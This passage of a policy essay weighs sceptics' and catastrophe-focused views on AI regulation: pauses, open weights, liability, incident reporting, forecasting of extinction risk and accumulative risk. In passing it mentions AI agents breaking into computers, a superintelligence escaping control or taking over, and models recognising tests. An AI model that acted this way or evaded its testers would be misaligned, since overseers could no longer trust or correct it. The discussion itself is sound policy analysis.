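Hodak's warning is exaggerated for a short pause, because the largest training runs need enormous data centres, and inspectors could watch a few dozen of those without watching ordinary people. The warning becomes more serious the longer a pause lasts, which is a real difficulty for Hendrycks. It hardly applies to the 60-to-90-day wait, because evaluators inside the companies could check how staff were using a new model. Rival countries are a separate problem. Lifland accepts that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and that this probably requires an agreement with China.

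### LeCun's attacks on a slowdown

LeCun has been much less patient with the proposals. In his 1 October interview with Forlini, he called Amodei and Altman's warnings that AI could kill everyone "incredibly destructive for everybody". Eleven days later in Seoul, he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and opposed calls to slow development, according to iNews24. He gave his usual reasons, that today's AI isn't clever enough and that progress is gradual.

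His comparison with jets in the same talk assumed that developers would follow proper safety standards. That assumption matters because regulators must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards. An equivalent system for AI would look a lot like the bills before Congress.

In November, LeCun replied on X to a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress, in which Amodei warned that nobody can monitor or take back a model once its weights are public. LeCun wrote that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", and called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism". According to Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, LeCun compared it to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press to keep control of dogma.

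Amodei wrote in July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That assessment fits poorly with LeCun's picture of Anthropic as a company trying to outlaw its competitors.

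LeCun still has grounds for concern, because the same test could affect open and closed models very differently. Nobody can withdraw an open model, and people who download one can remove its safeguards by training it further. A cautious regulator would therefore demand stronger evidence of safety before an open release, and might never approve the most capable open models. The comparison with printing doesn't remove this difficulty, because a downloaded agent may be able to break into a computer itself, while a book can only explain how.

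### When resilience would come too late

Resilience works best when damage is limited and people can learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare before a disaster, but preparation takes time. Suppose a model released next spring could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and a law requiring laboratories to check orders for genetic material would take three years to come into force. A resilience policy would leave people unprotected for most of those three years, and delaying the model's release could cover some of that gap.

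Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments have long spent far too little on preventing pandemics. They hope AI will add urgency. If it doesn't, resilience will remain a plan and won't protect people. Restrictions also depend on governments acting well, but a government can stop a release in days, whereas building laboratories and training staff may take years.

Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend robust policies, which remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. A 90-day wait does fairly well by this standard, since the government can lift it and the loss is about three months. Releasing the weights of a very capable model does badly because nobody can undo it. They would reply that a restriction can also do lasting damage by entrenching a few companies that then become too powerful to regulate. That is a fair reason to worry about permanent licences,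 but a weak reason to reject a short wait that applies to everyone.

They acknowledge that policies for spreading AI widely, including open releases and competition between developers, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice makes sense for most open models, but a government that changed course after a dangerous model was released could restrict only later releases.

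### Which rules do the sceptics support?

The sceptics disagree with one another about regulation. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that lawmakers should make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how companies organise themselves, which they call "a key way to pace the frontier", borrowing Amodei's phrase but meaning something different by it. For example, a standard might forbid a company from starting a hacking test until a security team that doesn't report to the researchers has approved the sandbox. This would slow the company down, but only as a side effect of making it careful.

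Kapoor and Narayanan want funding to turn known methods of control into tools that engineers can easily use. They also want standards for organisations, to help ensure that companies adopt the tools. These demands are stronger than any LeCun made in his October interviews, although he agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that companies ran the tests badly.

Gary Marcus went further, telling a US Senate committee in May 2023 that AI should pass a safety review before wide release, as medicines do. Such a review would resemble the MONITOR Act's approval system, which Narayanan and Kapoor would probably count as nonproliferation.

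Harm-focused researchers mostly want other strict rules, such as laws on training data and product liability. If Margaret Mitchell's rule against developing fully autonomous agents became law, it would be stricter than anything in Amodei's plan. A 90-day wait would do little for an artist whose pictures a company has already used, or for an applicant whom a hiring agent has rejected.

Liability has wide support, but its supporters may not agree on when a company should pay. For example, an AI agent might break into a shop's computers even though its developer took every reasonable precaution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting companies to be responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". Under that rule, the shop might get nothing. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against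 third parties, which could include the break-in. It is unclear from Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of their position which rule they prefer.

### Measures that both camps accept

Narayanan and Kapoor hope people will agree on policies that are useful whatever AI turns out to be. The 2026 proposals already show a good deal of agreement, at least between these two and people who fear catastrophe. LeCun's support for "proper safety standards" is too general to place him in the table.

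| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor | People who fear catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting failures | Companies should have to report harmful events | Amodei wants public disclosure of serious incidents, and Lifland agrees |
| Openness about risks | Developers of high-stakes systems should have to be transparent | Amodei and Lifland want companies to complete risk assessments |
| Liability | Companies should be liable for what their agents do | Amodei and Mowshowitz want to keep existing liability law and add regulation |
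| Stronger defences | Governments should help defenders to adopt AI | Hendrycks wants AI companies to help repair critical infrastructure |
| International cooperation | Governments should do more of it | Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety, and Lifland wants a deal to slow down |

Agreement is less certain once a test finds something dangerous. If outside evaluators discovered that an unreleased model could shut down a power station, both camps would want the company to report it and the station's owners to repair their systems. Amodei and the sponsors of the bills would also let the government block the model. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences for building or distributing powerful AI, but they could accept the government stopping a particular model on clear evidence, much as a regulator can stop the sale of a contaminated medicine. They would probably want the order to end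 once the power station was safe. Lifland would also want the company to stop building stronger models.

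## Are these positions compatible?

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept several of the same measures as people who fear catastrophe, but that doesn't show that the sceptics' own beliefs fit together. Most of the sceptics hold some combination of four claims:

- AI is overhyped.
- Developers should build AI, and people should use it.
- Present harms are serious.
- Catastrophe should not be a main concern.

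Narayanan and Kapoor accept all four positions. LeCun says much less than they do about present harms, and Bender doesn't want people to use today's products.

Two claims contradict each other if they can't both be true. They are in tension if a good reason to believe one is also a reason to doubt the other. A further premise may reconcile claims that are in tension.

| Pair of claims | Verdict | Premise that makes them fit |
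|---|---|---|
| AI is overhyped, and people should build and use it | Consistent | A product can be worth having even if it falls short of its advertising |
| AI is overhyped, and present harms are serious | Consistent | People come to harm by trusting products that don't work |
| AI is overhyped, and catastrophe should not be a main concern | In tension if the hype is only about timing | AI won't gain dangerous abilities later, or people will be ready when it does |
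| People should build and use AI, and present harms are serious | In tension | Institutions can repair or withdraw harmful products, and the benefits outweigh the harm that remains |
| People should build and use AI, and catastrophe should not be a main concern | Consistent | Wide use doesn't create a danger that nobody can reverse |
| Present harms are serious, and catastrophe should not be a main concern | In tension if the harms build up | Institutions repair the damage as fast as AI causes it |

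All four claims can be true at once. No two of them contradict each other, but that doesn't prove they are compatible as a group. Describing a world in which all four are true does. In such a world, AI reads scans and drafts letters, and companies advertise it as a genius. It wrongly denies some people jobs and benefits, courts correct most of the errors, and no system comes close to running a country. Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly this future.

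The clearest tension is between wanting people to use AI widely and thinking that its present harms are serious. If an AI hiring agent wrongly rejects one good applicant in 50, it will do ten times as much damage when ten times as many employers use it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that regulators and courts should remove products that don't work, but their position then depends on how well those institutions do so.

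Hype can also make a disaster more likely. A grid operator who believes an advertisement may put an unreliable program in charge of the power supply. Anyone who cites hype as a reason not to worry must therefore also assume that people will notice a program's faults before they depend on it.

### Expecting human-level AI without fearing it

LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, yet he has "zero concerns" about extinction. These beliefs are compatible, since a person can expect a city to build a nuclear power station without expecting it to melt down. But LeCun must also assume that a safe design will exist by the time machines become that capable, that everyone able to build such a machine will use that design, and that people will correct any failure in time.

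Suppose he is 95% sure of each premise. The chance that the design works and everyone uses it is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. In the other 10% of cases, there is a 5% chance that people fail to correct the problem, so the overall chance of an uncorrected failure is about 0.5%. To bring this down to one in a million, he would have to be more than 99.9% sure of each premise.

These figures are invented, and an uncorrected failure might not kill everyone. But the calculation treats the premises as independent, which favors LeCun's position, because a developer careless enough to skip the guardrails would probably be slow to notice a failure too. LeCun's beliefs are consistent, but "zero concerns" requires more confidence than anyone can reasonably have in a design nobody has tested at that level.

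### Too weak to be dangerous, but able to transform the economy

Some sceptics say that AI is too weak to threaten humanity and also that it will transform the economy. They might be referring to different times. AI could be weak in 2026 and transform the economy by 2050, but then its weakness today is not a reason to think it will be safe in 2050.

The two positions might also refer to different abilities, those that make AI useful and those that would make it dangerous. Electric motors transformed factories without being able to plan anything, and a program that only reads invoices could save businesses a lot of money without threatening anyone.

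A good check is to ask whether the ability that will produce the economic gain would also help someone cause a disaster. The ability to design medicines might, unlike the ability to read invoices. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-design AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. Writing software is similar, because a system that can find and repair faults in programs can also find faults to exploit.

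A sceptic who expects AI to discover drugs and write most of the world's software can't also argue that AI will be too weak to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly argue instead that people can stop even a very capable system from gaining power.

### What a 0.5% risk amounts to

Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive today. The expected loss is then 40 million lives, which is an average over 199 cases in 200 where nobody dies and one where everybody does. Most governments would do a great deal to prevent 40 million certain deaths, so "it probably won't happen" isn't a sufficient reason to ignore the risk.

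The calculation doesn't show which precautions are worthwhile, because that depends on how much each one reduces the risk, not just on how large the risk is. For example, a research programme that cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.49% would save an expected 800,000 lives.

Even fairly sceptical forecasters have put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 close to 0.5%. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", who specialise in prediction. A 0.38% chance still means an expected loss of about 30 million lives.

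Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if such numbers were reliable, even a 1% risk of a catastrophe on this scale would mean spending far more on prevention, and perhaps stopping AI development. A sceptic who wants to avoid that conclusion has three main answers.

### "Nobody can give a meaningful probability"

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, or calculate from a reliable model, as poker players do. Without either, the forecaster can only offer a personal judgement. Extinction caused by AI has no close precedent and nobody has a reliable model of it, so forecasters have only their judgement, and their judgements vary widely. A quarter of the AI experts in the tournament put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too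 close to zero to see on the chart.

A forecaster's success with other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate the probability of a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. But rare events hardly affect average scores, so with one standard scoring method it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

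This is a strong reason to distrust any particular number, including 0.5%, but not to treat the risk as zero. A reader commented below the essay that the uncertainty applies to both sides' claims. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. In a footnote, they explain that they left out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, partly because the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That rule is reasonable for a government considering a ban, but it doesn't help a scientist decide what to study.

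Another reader pointed out that a forecast depends on what people do about the danger. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and were certain that a planned mission would deflect it, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. Similarly, a forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 0.5% may be assuming that safety research will continue. If so, the forecast is not an argument for ending that research.

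Narayanan and Kapoor also compare some warnings to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. If the harm of extinction includes everyone who might ever be born, even the slightest risk of it can seem to outweigh everything else. This objection doesn't affect the figure of 40 million, which counts only people alive now.

### "Nothing useful can be done now"

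Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars was more persuasive in 2015, when researchers had no capable AI agents to study. It is now the weakest of the three answers, because companies can secure their test environments, limit what agents can access and search their records for misbehaviour, and this year's break-ins gave them good reason to do all three.

A sceptic could reply that such measures won't work on a superintelligence. That may be true, but it would strengthen the case for not building one until researchers had found better ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't make this argument, since they want governments to fund research and early-warning systems.

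### "The cures carry their own risks"

Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that some precautions could make matters worse. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people who want to limit control of AI to a small group tend to distrust its users. Developers who share that distrust may let the AI system make safety decisions itself and give it more private information to inform them. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that this would produce systems with more independence and more access, the kind that people who fear an AI takeover most want to avoid.

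People who give this answer take the danger seriously and compare it with others. Suppose a licensing system cut the chance of extinction from 0.5% to 0.4%, saving an expected 8 million lives. If it also added two percentage points to the chance of a war that would kill 400 million people, expected deaths from war would rise by 8 million, cancelling the benefit.

Sceptics who argue that safety measures would do more harm than the risks they address have to make that case for each measure separately. The argument is much stronger against permanent licences than against a duty to report failures. It is also in tension with the claim that nobody can estimate the risk, because comparing the two harms requires at least a rough idea of how bad each is.

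### Can researchers pursue both agendas?

The harm-focused and risk-focused agendas don't contradict each other, because a hiring agent can discriminate today and a more capable system could escape control in ten years. The two agendas can still compete for money, attention and legislation.

Competition for money depends on whether the total is fixed. Swoboda and colleagues point out that increased investment in AI could pay for work on both current and future problems. That applies to a growing field, but a foundation with a fixed budget can spend more on one only by spending less on the other. Competition for attention seems weaker among the public, since the Zurich experiments found no clear sign that extinction headlines made people less worried about present harms. It is stronger among editors and legislators, who have limited space and time.

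One law can include rules against both catastrophe and abuse of power, but these aims sometimes need opposite rules. Containing a superintelligence would require central control over AI, whereas protecting people from powerful companies and governments requires spreading control more widely. Narayanan and Kapoor call this tension "inescapable". More money would not resolve it, and it also causes the dispute over open-weight models.

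### Sudden takeover and slow collapse

In a 2023 interview with CNN, Geoffrey Hinton said that his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh cites this as an example of a division she thinks is mistaken. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the chance of a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk is the chance that many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

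She illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040:

1. Convincing fakes become so common that people can hardly hold a rational public debate.
2. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks.
3. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and mass surveillance has eroded trust in governments.
4. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
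5. Financial markets crash and riots spread, while distrust and disinformation prevent governments from coordinating a response.
6. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The scenario involves no superintelligence, and harm-focused researchers already study much of what happens in its first three steps. If the scenario is plausible, work on disinformation or surveillance also reduces existential risk.

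Harms accumulate when they occur faster than institutions can repair them. Suppose AI does 12 units of damage to a country's institutions each year, repairs remove 10 units, and the institutions collapse when unrepaired damage reaches 100 units. They would last 50 years. If repairs removed 12 units a year, the institutions would never collapse. Kasirzadeh worries that damage in one area makes other problems harder to fix. For example, people may no longer trust a government enough to follow its instructions in an emergency.

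She replies to the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread around the world, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered. Another objection is that nobody could predict such a complicated process. She answers that the complexity is realistic and that researchers could study it with computer simulations. She accepts that researchers still need ways to recognise when the damage is approaching a dangerous level. Her hypothesis will be hard to test until they have them.

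Narayanan and Kapoor say the change of focus they recommend is roughly a move from decisive to accumulative risk. They want more attention to slow harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. But they think Kasirzadeh's account relies too much on attackers, whereas they worry about "the current path of capitalism", in which companies and governments use AI to pursue their ordinary interests. They also object that slow harms, though extremely serious, are unlikely to be existential.

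The objection about attackers is mostly a difference of emphasis, because a divided and distrustful society would cope badly with any shock. Their doubt about existential harm matters more to whether their beliefs are compatible. A person can consistently call present harms serious and give catastrophe a low priority if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. But if Kasirzadeh is right, anyone who thinks present harms are serious and growing has good reason to make catastrophe a main concern.

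The two positions are closer on policy. Resilience means repairing damage faster, which a society facing accumulative risk needs to do. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, along with central oversight of the most advanced AI to deal with decisive risk. Narayanan and Kapoor could support the network, but would probably oppose central oversight if it included licences.

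Harm-focused researchers don't need this theory to justify their work. An employer that unfairly rejects an applicant wrongs her, whether or not such cases cause a civilisation to collapse.

### Reporting, liability and testing

The same law can help with both kinds of danger, but seldom to the same degree.

| Measure | Present harm | Catastrophe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows which products hurt people, and how | Reveals small failures of control and harms that are building up | Comes too late if the first serious failure is irreversible |
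| Liability | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Encourages care, but only up to the amount a company can lose | Victims may be unable to prove what caused the harm |
| Pre-release testing | Can catch some discrimination and leaks of private data before anyone suffers | Can reveal dangerous abilities while the developer can still withhold the model | Testers can't foresee every use, and a model may recognise a test |

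Incident reporting serves the two purposes most evenly. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it includes only failures that journalists chose to cover. A newspaper will report that an AI agent attacked another company, but probably not that a hiring program rejected someone for taking a career break. A law requiring companies to report incidents could reveal both kinds of failure, if the companies noticed them.

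Liability works much better for present harms than for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $500 million. Its owners would have no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a precaution that removed the danger, even though it would spare society $10 billion in expected damage. A company that sells hiring software can usually afford to compensate the people it harms, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a much stronger reason to be careful.

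Narayanan and Kapoor are most doubtful about measures that depend on identifying risks before people use a system. Their example is Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers had apparently not expected anyone to exchange more than a few messages with it. This is a good reason not to rely on testing alone, especially for harms that depend on where and how people use a product. But testing is the only one of the three measures meant to find problems before release, so it matters most if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about catastrophe.

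### Attempts to join the two communities

Several researchers have tried to bring the fields together. Harding and Kirk-Giannini proposed a shared definition of AI safety. Roytburg and Miller, who found that most collaborations stay within one community, made more practical suggestions:

- Researchers could create shared tests. For example, a model might have to resist attempts to get round its safety rules while also treating different groups fairly.
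- Conferences could hold joint sessions that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields.
- Each field could borrow the other's methods. Safety researchers' tools for looking inside a model could help auditors find the source of a bias, and ethics researchers' ways of consulting the public could help developers decide which values a model should follow.

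The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the main attempt to give the two communities a shared institution. Roytburg and Miller, whose paper IASEAI published in its conference proceedings in July 2026, praise the association but observe that even its calls for papers tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes four ways the AI ethics and AI safety communities deal with each other. They can attack each other, refuse to engage, share conferences while talking past each other, or work on common problems while being open about their disagreements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer the last, so they looked for common problems in 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. One of the two researchers read every paper's title and abstract and sorted the papers by the risks and remedies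 they covered.

A comparison of AI ethics and AI safety papers found considerable overlap. Both fields study how to explain AI systems' decisions, why benchmarks are unreliable, how to govern AI and how to prevent malicious use. But ethics researchers often involve the people affected by a system in their work, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers study ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, which the ethics papers didn't cover.

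Researchers can also study the same topic for different reasons. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics researchers want explanations that help people hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want explanations that help prevent failures. An applicant rejected by a hiring agent needs a reason she can understand and challenge. An engineer may need to know which part of the network responds to a hidden instruction, but that would be of little use to the applicant.

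Papers on AI safety and AI ethics have grown more alike in content, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that part of the recent change may come from AI writing tools that make all papers sound similar. Researchers can also write about the same subjects without working together. Roytburg and Miller's data end in 2025, which is too early to show whether IASEAI has changed who collaborates with whom.

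Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately left out disputes where the two fields' goals may be incompatible, and they say researchers still need a way to settle them. They also acknowledge that compromise can sometimes weaken regulation or help a company look more responsible than it is. A joint conference could publish good papers for and against releasing a powerful open-weight model, but someone would still have to decide whether to release it.
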